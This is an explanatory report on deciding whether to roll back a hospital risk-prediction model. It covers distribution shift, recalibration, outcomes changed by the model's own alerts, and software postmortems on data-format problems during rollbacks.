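The first factor on the right measures how much more common such a record is among patients who go to intensive care than among those who don't. Under label shift this factor stays the same, and only the odds for the whole ward change. If π₀ is the outcome rate in the older version's training data and π₁ is today's rate, then

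true odds today = predicted odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Suppose the older version learned from a ward where 10% of patients needed intensive care, and the rate is now 20%. The ward's odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a ratio of 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has predicted odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.5625, so the patient's true risk is 0.5625/1.5625, or 36%. If doctors start treatment at a predicted risk of 30%, they will miss this patient and everyone else whose predicted risk is between 16% and 30%, because a prediction of 16% now means a true risk of 30%. The operator can correct this by multiplying every patient's odds by 2.25 or by lowering the threshold to 16%. Doctors would treat the same patients either way.

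The correction needs a good estimate of today's outcome rate. If 40 of 200 recent patients needed intensive care, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 14% to 26%, and the corrected risk could be from about 28% to 44%. That range includes the treatment threshold. If 200 of 1,000 patients needed intensive care, the range for the corrected risk narrows to between 32% and 40%, which is entirely above the threshold, so the decision to treat is clear.

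Each version needs its own correction factor. If the current version was trained on data from a ward with an outcome rate of 15%, its factor is 1.42. After both corrections, the versions differ only in how well they use the patient's record. An outdated outcome rate is therefore a poor reason to reject either version.

The formula is wrong, however, if the outcome rate rose because the ward admitted sicker patients. Under that kind of covariate shift, a correct prediction of 20% is still correct, and the formula would wrongly raise it to 36%. The operator can't tell which case applies from the outcome rate alone, and has to count how many recent patients with predictions near 20% needed intensive care.

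### Covariate shift and concept drift

A model that gave the right risk for every possible record would stay right under covariate shift. Real models are usually right only on average over groups of patients, and the average depends on who is in the group. Suppose the older version ignores age and predicts a 10% risk for both younger patients, whose true risk is 8%, and very old patients, whose true risk is 28%. If one in ten of these patients is very old, the average risk is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10%, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If half of them are very old, the average risk is 18%, so the 10% prediction is too low on average, even though neither group's risk has changed.

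A good calibration record from an earlier ward can therefore hide errors that a new mix of patients will expose. (If the hospital did not record age at all, the same change would look like concept drift, because patients with identical records would now have a higher risk.)

Concept drift can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose a patient with neither of two warning signs has odds of 0.1, the first sign triples the odds, and the second doubles them. The older version correctly predicts 23% for a patient with only the first sign and 17% for a patient with only the second. Then a new treatment makes the first sign less dangerous, so that it raises the odds by only half. The first patient's true risk is now 13%, below the second patient's 17%, but the older version still ranks the first patient higher. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number would not correct the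 order, so the model needs new weights.

If a new treatment instead halves every patient's odds, the model's ranking of patients still holds, and multiplying the predicted odds by a single factor corrects the probabilities, as under label shift. The choice of remedy depends less on the kind of shift than on whether all patients' odds have changed by the same factor.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

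In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model at one Chinese hospital to predict which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine, then tested it on 122 patients at another. The model ranked patients by risk about equally well at both hospitals, with a c-statistic of 0.896 on test patients at the first and 0.892 at the second. But it predicted too many cases at the second hospital, about 29 when 18 occurred (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.613).

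The model's predictions were also far too extreme. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope b in

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted risk and P is the risk that best fits the observed outcomes. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread correctly, and here it was 0.304. The odds at a predicted risk of 50% are 19 times those at 5%, but with this slope the fitted odds differ by a factor of only about 2.5.

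Label shift is an unlikely cause, because the outcome rates at the two hospitals were almost equal, at 15.2% and 14.8%. The patients did differ in other ways. For example, a mutation that was among the model's most important predictors occurred in 7.5% of the training patients and 23.8% of those at the second hospital. The size of the error is very uncertain with only 18 cases, and the comparison is between two hospitals rather than two periods. But an operator who checks an older version's c-statistic, finds it unchanged, and restores the version without looking at its probabilities runs the same risk.

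### How clinical scores have aged

A model's training data are older than its release date suggests. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window of training data, the model will be calibrated to the middle of the window. If the rate rises from 10% to 20% in those years, the model reflects a rate of about 15%, so it is already out of date when released, and the version before it is more so.

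While EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths after heart surgery, patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. These changes raised their predicted risk even as actual mortality fell. Van Calster and colleagues report a suggestion that surgeons had become more willing to operate on such patients because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Jenkins and colleagues cite Hickey and colleagues, who let the score's weights vary over time and found that they changed. Adjusting the score's overall level would have removed most of the overestimate on average, but probably not for every kind of patient.

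Researchers studying kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals built several types of model on admissions from 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If label shift had been the only change, every model would have needed the same correction, multiplying the predicted odds by 0.79, which turns a prediction of 20% into about 16.5%.

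Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days, and found that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regression models. The kidney-injury models began to differ when the relations between predictors and outcome changed. An older version's age is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy, especially if the hospital has since switched to another type of model.

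Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, tried to separate a change in overall risk from a change in the weights. They divided 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around the Polish region of Silesia between 2010 and 2020 into five equal groups by date. They fitted a model to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The c-statistic on the unseen groups was between 0.752 and 0.795, and the calibration slope was between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last group, the model predicted a mortality of 44.4%, but 40.5% of patients died. The calibration intercept a was −0.204, so correcting for it multiplies each patient's predicted odds of death by about 0.82 and turns a prediction of 50% into 45%.

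Liberski and colleagues conclude that the level of risk had drifted but the weights had not. That kind of drift is the easiest to repair, but a slope near 1 is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. The slope summarizes all the weights in one number, so it can stay near 1 if some weights become too large and others too small. When the researchers tested the predictors one by one inside the model, 15 of the 37 had a significantly different relation to death than before. Such changes may matter little for the average patient but a great deal for patients with a particular condition.

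Some of the apparent change over time also reflected a change in which hospitals contributed patients, as the number of contributing units fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last. Of the 48 characteristics examined individually, 22 changed their association with death, but only six of these did so after adjustment for the hospital and the patients' other characteristics. For example, high blood pressure was associated with lower mortality at first and higher mortality later, while the share of patients with the diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 61.1%. The diagnosis had probably come to cover a broader group of patients, since the effect of high blood pressure on the body is unlikely to have reversed.

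### Two generations on the same patients

A rollback decision requires testing successive versions of a model on the same recent patients. None of these studies does that, and published tests of this kind are scarce. The closest is *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024), which examines SPARRA, a score that estimates almost every Scottish resident's risk of emergency admission to hospital within a year. The paper compares version 3, which had been in use since 2012 or 2013, with the new version 4 on 12.8 million records from 4.8 million people.

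Version 4 had a c-statistic of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3, and was better calibrated. It also ranked patients better in the subgroups examined, which were defined by age, deprivation and medical history. Among the 50,000 people that each version placed at highest risk, version 4 identified about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission, a gain that would be lost by rolling back to version 3.

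The comparison favored version 4 in two ways, though. Version 4 was tested on people who were not in its training data, but over the same years that data covered. Doctors also had access to version 3's scores throughout, so they may have prevented some of the admissions it predicted. Version 4's advantage on later patients could be smaller.

Up-to-date records mattered more than the choice of version. A model that Liley and colleagues trained once and supplied with new records kept its accuracy for three years. When they instead calculated each person's score once and kept using it, accuracy fell over the following years by visibly more than the difference between versions 3 and 4. An operator who finds that an old model has become less accurate should first check that it is still receiving up-to-date records.

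### Outcomes that the model has changed

When an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the hospital records a false alarm, so a correct prediction can look wrong. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the more effective a model and its treatment are, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the effect in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity (the share of events it caught) was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. The researchers warn that hospitals could update or even abandon a good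 model as a result.

Comparing versions is harder still, because the effect falls unevenly on them. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients would need intensive care without early treatment. The current version raises 100 alerts and catches 40 of the 60. The older version, running in shadow, would also have raised 100 alerts and caught 30, of whom the current version caught 20 and missed 10. Staff treat only the patients flagged by the current version. The number of alerts that seem correct then depends on how well the treatment works:

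| Share of events prevented after an alert | Current version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 |
| Half | 20 | 20 |
| Three quarters | 10 | 15 |

When treatment is very effective, the older version looks better even though it is worse. Three quarters of the patients the current version correctly flags avoid intensive care because they are treated, so they are not counted as successes. The 10 patients whom only the older version flagged go untreated and reach intensive care, so they count in the older version's favor. A rollback based on these figures would reduce the number of patients caught in time from 40 to 30.

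The operator can correct the figures by adding back the events that treatment prevented. If treatment prevented half of the events, the current version's 100 alerts preceded 20 transfers and helped prevent 20 more, so 40% of the alerts were correct, not 20%. For the older version, the operator adds back only the 10 prevented events that it would also have flagged. Ansari and colleagues give formulas for a model in use, but these require an estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate depends on having recorded every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that the record is complete.

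Withholding the score for a random sample of patients would avoid the assumption, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this could put patients at risk once the score is part of normal care. Without either method, the operator can still check the current version's calibration below the alert threshold if staff respond only to alerts, because the score then has not changed the outcomes of patients without alerts.

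The bias reverses when staff use a poor prediction as a reason to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with a good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they don't receive radiotherapy, although their tumors respond better to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted. Its c-statistic therefore rises after deployment, and an operator comparing versions would see the harmful one improve.

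Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes. The operator therefore has to know what staff do with a prediction before judging whether a change in accuracy is good or bad.

### Retraining on influenced outcomes

Training a new version of a model on outcomes that the old version influenced can also make the new version worse. Suppose patients with a certain record have a 40% risk without early treatment and 20% with it. The original version predicts 40%, the ward treats these patients, and only 20% have the event. A new version trained on these outcomes predicts 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new version raises no alert, the ward stops the treatment, and the risk returns to 40%. The older version looked miscalibrated, but it predicted the risk without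 treatment, which was the number doctors needed.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process with records of 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care admissions into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. They changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if treatment had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated these steps.

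Even when the model saved only 5% of these patients, one retraining lowered the c-statistic from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors who correctly got no alert) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Excluding treated patients from the training data, or adding a variable to mark them, did not fully restore specificity.

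A model can also damage the data used to train models that predict other outcomes. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury model that prevented some deaths from kidney injury. A mortality model trained on the resulting records had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63 when the kidney-injury model prevented 5% of the events it predicted, and 0.54 when it prevented half. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the study's published version, the models trained later did worse than the original in every scenario.

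This is the best evidence that an older version can be better because it is older, but it comes from a simulation. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as safe, to represent neglect, so prevented deaths may not account for the whole decline. They evaluated the retrained models against the altered outcomes, which could make a model look worse than it was. A hospital should treat the result as a reason to test the original version, and should record which patients staff treated because of an alert.

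### The test before a rollback

The operator runs the older version in shadow on current patients, with the preprocessing and threshold it would have after a rollback. Each prediction should use only data that was available at the time. A record retrieved a month later may contain laboratory results that arrived after the decision, which would make the older version look more accurate than it could be in use. Both versions have to score the same patients, because the c-statistic depends on how varied the patients are. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

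Once the outcomes are known, the operator fits the calibration equation for each version. To measure the level, the operator fixes the slope b at 1 and estimates the intercept a, which is negative if the predictions are too high on average. The operator then estimates the slope, which is below 1 if the predictions are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close to the average.

| Result on recent patients | What is wrong | What could fix it |
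|---|---|---|
| Intercept near 0, slope near 1 | Nothing, on average | No correction needed |
| Intercept far from 0, slope near 1 | The overall level | A new intercept |
| Slope far from 1, ranking still good | The spread of the predictions | A new intercept and slope |
| Poor ranking, or errors that differ between groups | Probably the weights | A different version or new training |

The operator should repeat the test in important subgroups, because errors in different groups can cancel out. If 15% of medical patients and 5% of surgical patients need intensive care, and the groups are the same size, a version that predicts 10% for every patient is right on average but wrong for both groups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* does this for a score used at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, checking its calibration in different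 groups of patients and then recalibrating it.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 events (cases of the less common outcome). At an outcome rate of 10%, that means 1,000 to 2,000 patients. With 100 events, the ratio of observed to expected events is uncertain by about 20% in either direction, and with 200 events by about 14%. The thyroid study had 18 events and a ratio of 0.613, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.94. Each subgroup also needs enough events, so a small hospital may be able to test only its largest subgroups.

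Finally, the operator should compare the versions at the threshold that staff use. A common measure is net benefit,

(correct alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients,

where t is the threshold. A ward that acts at a risk of 30% implicitly accepts seven false alerts for every three correct ones, so each false alert counts as 3/7 of a correct one.

Small errors matter most near the threshold. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes T-MACS, a score that classes patients with chest pain as suitable for immediate discharge if their risk is below 2%. Its published formula gives a risk of 1.9% for a patient with a troponin level of 9 and no other warning sign. If everyone's odds rose by half, that patient's true risk would be 2.8%, but the score would still be 1.9% and would still support sending the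 patient home.

### Recalibrating instead of rolling back

If a version ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities, recalibration is usually better than a rollback. The plan that Reynard and colleagues set out for T-MACS includes a simple form of it, which calculates

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

with a and b estimated from recent patients. Everything else in the model stays the same, and so does the ranking as long as b is positive. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses a closely related method, Platt scaling, because it suits small datasets.

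A hypothetical ward shows why the operator should recalibrate before comparing versions. Of its 1,000 patients, 500 have a 5% true risk of needing intensive care, 300 have a 20% risk and 200 have a 45% risk, so 175 will need it. The alert threshold is 30%. The current version separates the three groups perfectly, but it was trained on a ward where every patient's odds were 2.25 times lower, so it predicts 2%, 10% and 27% and raises no alerts. The older version was trained when patients needed intensive care as often as they do today. Its probabilities are right on average, but it mixes up the groups, and its 200 alerts go to 100 patients from the highest-risk group and 100 from the middle one.

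| Option | Alerts | Correct alerts | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roll back to the older version | 200 | 65 | 7 |
| Recalibrate the current version | 200 | 90 | 43 |

Comparing the two versions as they stand would favor the rollback, which is better than doing nothing. But recalibrating the current version by multiplying its odds by 2.25 finds 25 more patients with the same number of alerts. Recalibrating the older version would not help, because its probabilities are already right on average and recalibration would not separate the groups. A fair comparison requires recalibrating both versions first. If the older version then ranks today's patients better, the operator can restore it with the recalibration applied.

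*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled test of the odds correction. The model predicts large aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. These aneurysms occurred in 2.39% of the training patients, and the researchers artificially raised this share to 49.05% to give the model more examples of them. This is a deliberate label shift, and under the correction a prediction of 50% should mean a risk of about 2.5%.

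On 699 test patients, the uncorrected model predicted almost 20 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Changing only the intercept brought the ratio of observed to expected cases from 0.054 to 1.00 and left the slope at 0.94. The researchers chose the intercept using the same patients, which makes the ratio of 1.00 less impressive. With only 16 aneurysms among these patients, the slope could have been anywhere from 0.43 to 1.46.

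The correction also reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, from 0.201 to 0.022. But predicting a 2.3% risk for every child would also have scored 0.022. Recalibration corrected the overall level of predicted risk but did not improve the model's modest ability to distinguish children who had the outcome from those who did not (c-statistic 0.732).

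Recalibration fails when the model's weights are wrong, and it can be dangerous when the model has influenced the outcomes. In the earlier example of patients whose risk falls from 40% to 20% with treatment, recalibrating on the recorded outcomes would lower the prediction to 20% and stop the alerts, just as retraining would. The operator has to correct the outcomes for the effect of treatment before recalibrating.

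### When the older version is the better choice

The older version may be right again if the population has returned to an earlier state. Suppose a hospital trained its current version during an epidemic, when 20% of patients needed intensive care, and the rate has since fallen back to 10%. When the current version predicts a 36% risk, the true risk is now 20%, as the older version predicts. If only the rate has changed, recalibrating the current version works equally well and keeps any other improvements.

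A rollback is better than fitting a new intercept and slope if the epidemic also changed the model's weights. During COVID-19, a low oxygen level in a patient who seemed otherwise well could be an early sign of severe disease, and a version trained in those months might give it a weight that is wrong for today's patients. Jenkins and colleagues expected vaccination, growing immunity and mutations of the virus to change the strength of such predictors. A new intercept and slope cannot correct one weight on its own, but the older version does not have the temporary weight. The test on recent patients should then show a good slope and better ranking for the older version, including in patients with the signs that the epidemic affected. If it doesn't, the population has not returned to its earlier state.

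The case for a rollback is clearest when the current version learned from corrupted data. Suppose a laboratory feed repeated the same lactate value for every patient for six months, and the hospital trained a new version on those months. The new version ignores lactate, which often rises in severe illness, because a constant value could not help it predict anything. After the hospital repairs the feed, two patients who differ only in their lactate still get the same prediction, and recalibrating the new version cannot change that. The older version can distinguish them because it learned from real lactate values.

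The broken feed has to be repaired before the rollback. Until it is repaired, the older version may do worse than the current one, because it relies on a value that is wrong.

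## What software postmortems show about rolling back data and state

An older model that does better on today's patients still has to run in today's software and use data stored by newer versions. Postmortems, the reports software engineers write to explain outages, describe some rollbacks that ended the problem within an hour and others that made it worse. Most of the incidents below did not involve a model's predictions, but a deployed model depends on the same kinds of databases, settings and servers.

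### How often engineers end an incident by rolling back

Rollback is popular because it is fast and doesn't require a diagnosis first. Two studies of Microsoft's records measured how often rollback ends an incident. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers severe incidents in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Satarin's 2023 talk on the study gives its results for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies severe incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's customers access to GPT models.

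| What ended the incident | Microsoft Teams | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding servers | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer, partner or other outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

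Rollback was the most common remedy for the Teams incidents, and correcting code or configuration by hand took significantly longer. Coding errors caused 27% of the Teams incidents and 21.5% of the AI incidents, but engineers ended only about 8% of the incidents in each group by correcting code. In the AI services, they ended 8.9% of incidents by reversing a deployment and 6.3% by reversing a configuration change. In one case, new code for running models did not work with the code for fine-tuning them, and engineers returned the affected regions to the earlier version.

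Rollbacks ended only 15.2% of the AI incidents, in part because many incidents had no change to reverse, such as those caused by worn-out chips, network failures or customers' mistakes. Code and configuration problems, which a rollback had a realistic chance of fixing, caused 46% of the incidents. If all the rollbacks were in that group, they ended about a third of the incidents in it.

The figures count only what finally worked, so they don't give a success rate. If engineers tried a rollback, saw no improvement and then corrected the code, the incident would probably count as a code fix. The difference between the two columns is also weak evidence that rollback suits AI services less. With 152 incidents, the Teams share could plausibly be from 16% to 29%, and company policy kept Chen and colleagues from publishing the size of their sample. Poor answers from a model, the kind of problem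 an operator would call drift, made up only 10.7% of the AI incidents. Most of the others were slow or failing services and failed deployments.

### Old code and new data

Suppose the hospital score stores each patient's latest lactate result, and a seriously ill patient has a level of 36 milligrams per deciliter. The original software stores

lactate: 36

A new release switches to millimoles per liter, the unit that the laboratory now uses, and stores the same result as

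lactate: 4.0

A week later the hospital rolls back to the old code for an unrelated reason, but the record still contains 4.0. The old code treats this as 4 milligrams per deciliter, a very low value, so a seriously ill patient gets a safe score, with no crash or error message.

If the new release had stored the text "4.0 mmol/L" instead, the old code would probably have stopped with an error when it tried to read it, and staff would have noticed at once. Engineers call a change in format a difference in syntax, and a change in meaning within the same format a difference in semantics.

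The damage lasts as long as the wrong values stay in use. If staff repeat the blood test every day, the old code replaces most of the wrong values within a day. A value that the hospital records once per admission stays wrong until the patient leaves. The hospital can convert the affected records back only if it knows which version of the code wrote each one. It can't tell from the number alone, since 4.0 is a possible result in either unit.

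The hospital could instead restore the whole database from a backup made before the update. The old code could then read everything, but the hospital would lose the week of blood results recorded since. Rolling back only the code avoids that loss but leaves data that the old version may misread.

### Changing a format in stages

An article by Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, reports that the most common reason Amazon can't roll back software is a change in how programs store data or exchange messages. It describes how engineers can avoid this problem by spreading the change over several releases. They first release code that reads both the old and new formats, later start writing the new format, and remove the old one last.

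| Release | Reads | Writes | Why returning to the previous release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old format | Old format | |
| 2 | Both | Old format | Every record is still in the old format |
| 3 | Both | New format | Release 2 can read both |
| 4 | New format | New format | Release 3 can read both |

In the lactate example, release 2 also needs a way to tell the formats apart. Amazon's engineers store a format number with the data. A new hospital record might then read "format 2, lactate 4.0", and the code would treat any record without a format number as using the old unit. Before release 4, the hospital has to convert every remaining old record, which engineers call backfilling.

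Each release can be rolled back to the one before it, but once release 3 has written a record, Amazon can't safely return to release 1, which can't read the new format. Amazon therefore waits between releases 2 and 3, usually for a few days, until a return to release 1 seems unnecessary. Its engineers also check that every server has received release 2, because a server that missed it would fail as soon as the others began to write the new format.

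Making each format change safe protects early rollbacks much better than late ones. An operator who wants last year's risk score back may have to go back past several completed format changes, even though each was safe when engineers made it. The operator can avoid this by separating the model from the software that reads the data and running the old weights inside current software. Somebody then has to write and test code that turns today's records into the inputs the old weights expect.

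Messages between servers can cause the same trouble as stored records. In Pokkunuri's example, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if no signal arrives in time. A new release changes the interval to ten seconds. While both releases are running, servers on the old one keep closing their connections to servers on the new one. A rollback also passes through this mixed state, so it can interrupt the service even when each version works well on its own. The remedy is again to make every server accept the longer interval before any server uses it.

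Adding a field to a record is simpler, provided that old code keeps fields it does not recognize when it saves the record again. Otherwise data can be lost, as happened in an outage of Microsoft's Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their cloud services. Redmondmag (2025) reports that during an earlier outage that day, automated scripts moved some of the portal's traffic away from its usual network, Azure Front Door. The scripts used an older version of a programming interface that lacked one of the configuration values, so their calls deleted it. Front Door's endpoints then wrongly reported that they were unhealthy, and traffic stopped. Microsoft returned the portal to its old route, but this did not restore the deleted value, and some management pages remained unreachable.

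### Upgrade failures and rollback failures

The best statistics on incompatible data come from upgrades. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) analyzed 123 failures that users and developers reported in eight widely used systems for storing and processing data across many servers. Cassandra and HDFS accounted for 82 of these failures. The researchers counted only failures that arise during the change from one version to another, not faults that a fresh installation of the new version would also have.

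In 63% of the failures, the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about data. About 60% of those cases involved stored data and 40% involved messages between servers, so incompatible stored data caused roughly 38% of all the failures. Two thirds of the incompatibilities were in syntax and one third were in semantics. In Mesos, which manages groups of servers, a new version expected an ID in every saved checkpoint. The old version had never written one, so every worker machine crashed after the upgrade.

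Two thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general, and 63% reached users before anyone caught them. While 70% had obvious symptoms such as crashes, the rest were harder to notice. Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, describe one from Cassandra, in which a request for a single row returned two rows after an upgrade. It happened only if a user had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the boundary of a storage block. Their automated tests found 15 more data-format faults in current versions of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. Six crashed the whole group of servers, and four lost or corrupted data.

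All these figures concern upgrades, in which new code reads old data. In a rollback, old code has to read new data, and there are reasons to expect this to fail at least as often, though nobody seems to have measured the rate. Developers who change a format can write code to convert old records, although they made mistakes in that code in 24 of the cases Zhang and colleagues studied. The developers of the older version could not have written code for a format that did not exist yet, unless they had planned the change in stages. The sample may also overrepresent failures that a rollback could not fix because, as Zhang and colleagues note, users who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it.

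Individual reports confirm that rollbacks do fail in this way. Apache's *Running rollback on new-version namenode destroys namespace* describes a fault in HDFS, which keeps its directory of files on a server called the NameNode. A developer created a directory with version 0.20, upgraded it to version 0.22 and then ran the rollback command from the newer version. The command should not have run, but it labeled the directory as version 0.20 and left the contents in the 0.22 format. The NameNode crashed during its next startup.

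A rollback can also return one part of a system to an earlier moment than another. Cloudera's *Step 2*, part of a guide to upgrading HDFS, covers a program that starts writing a file before the upgrade and finishes afterwards. After a rollback, the NameNode's record of the file dates from the last time the program forced a save, while the servers that hold the contents have a later version. The data are intact, but the record and the contents don't match, so an administrator has to recover the file. Some upgrades have no supported way to roll back. Reddit had this problem during an outage in March 2023.

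### Knight Capital and the reused flag

In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital made an incident worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched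 the function on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the program started on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the other seven servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC does not estimate how much of the loss came from the seven servers.

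The rollback restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag, much as the lactate record kept its new unit. The 2005 change to the counting had also altered the old code, so it was no longer the code that had worked in 2003. Code that nobody runs can stop working without anyone noticing, and so can a retired model whose inputs and thresholds have since changed.

Knight could have made the rollback harmless by splitting the change into two releases. It could have deleted Power Peg in the first, checked all eight servers, and only then begun to use the flag in the second. Uninstalling the second release would then have left no code on the servers that responded to the flag.

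The SEC's order on Knight Capital is good evidence of what happened but poor evidence of why people acted as they did. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that the order cannot serve as a postmortem. The SEC wrote it to establish which rules Knight had broken, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The order does not explain why the staff removed the new code. They may well have suspected that code because it was the most recent change, which is usually a sensible guess.

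Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, even if nobody knew which code was at fault. The SEC criticized Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do that. For a hospital score, the equivalent is to switch off the alerts and have staff assess patients without them. This has its own drawbacks, but it does not depend on guessing correctly which version is safe.

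### A "last known good" configuration that was not good

Many systems save a copy of the last working configuration so that they can return to it automatically. On October 29, 2025, the saved copy in Azure Front Door, which passes internet traffic to customers' websites and to many of Microsoft's own services, contained the same fault as the live one. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customer websites.

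*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains how the fault got into the saved copy. When a customer changes a setting, Front Door sends the new configuration to a few sites first and then to more, checking at each stage that the servers are healthy. If the rollout succeeds, the system saves the configuration as "last known good". At the time, the whole process took about 5 to 10 minutes.

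On October 29, changes made under two versions of the management software produced a configuration that the servers could load but not safely discard. Each server loaded it, served traffic normally and passed its health checks. Later, when a background task tried to free the memory used by old configurations, a hidden error crashed the server's main process. By then the configuration had reached every site and the system had saved it as good.

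The label "last known good" meant only that the configuration had passed its checks during the rollout. Operators of AI models can easily make the same mistake of labeling a version good too early. If a hospital marks a new version of a score as good after a first day without apparent problems, but the outcomes take a month to arrive, the label is weak evidence that the version works. The hospital should keep the previous version until it knows enough outcomes, and keep more than one earlier version in case the latest saved one is also bad.

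Microsoft has since made the servers finish processing before they report success, so a bad configuration shows up within ten seconds at each stage. It lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes, and its engineers can now return to any earlier saved configuration, not only the latest. It also blocked all customers' configuration changes from October 29 to November 5 while it added safeguards. Some critical Microsoft services now have a separate set of servers running a day-old configuration. The delay gives slow faults time to appear, but those servers also lack any useful change from the past day, such as a new rule to block an attack.

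### Damage that outlasts the fault

Even a clean saved copy would not have ended the Front Door outage quickly, because after the main process crashed, each server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft has changed the design so that if the main process crashes, the processes serving traffic keep running on their existing configuration.

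CrowdStrike's 2024 outage was harder to reverse because the damage was on customers' own computers. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed 8.5 million systems, and Han and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch in data format. CrowdStrike reversed the update, but a computer that crashes every time it starts can't download a correction, so somebody has to repair it by other means. Reversing an update of this kind protects only the machines that have not yet loaded it.

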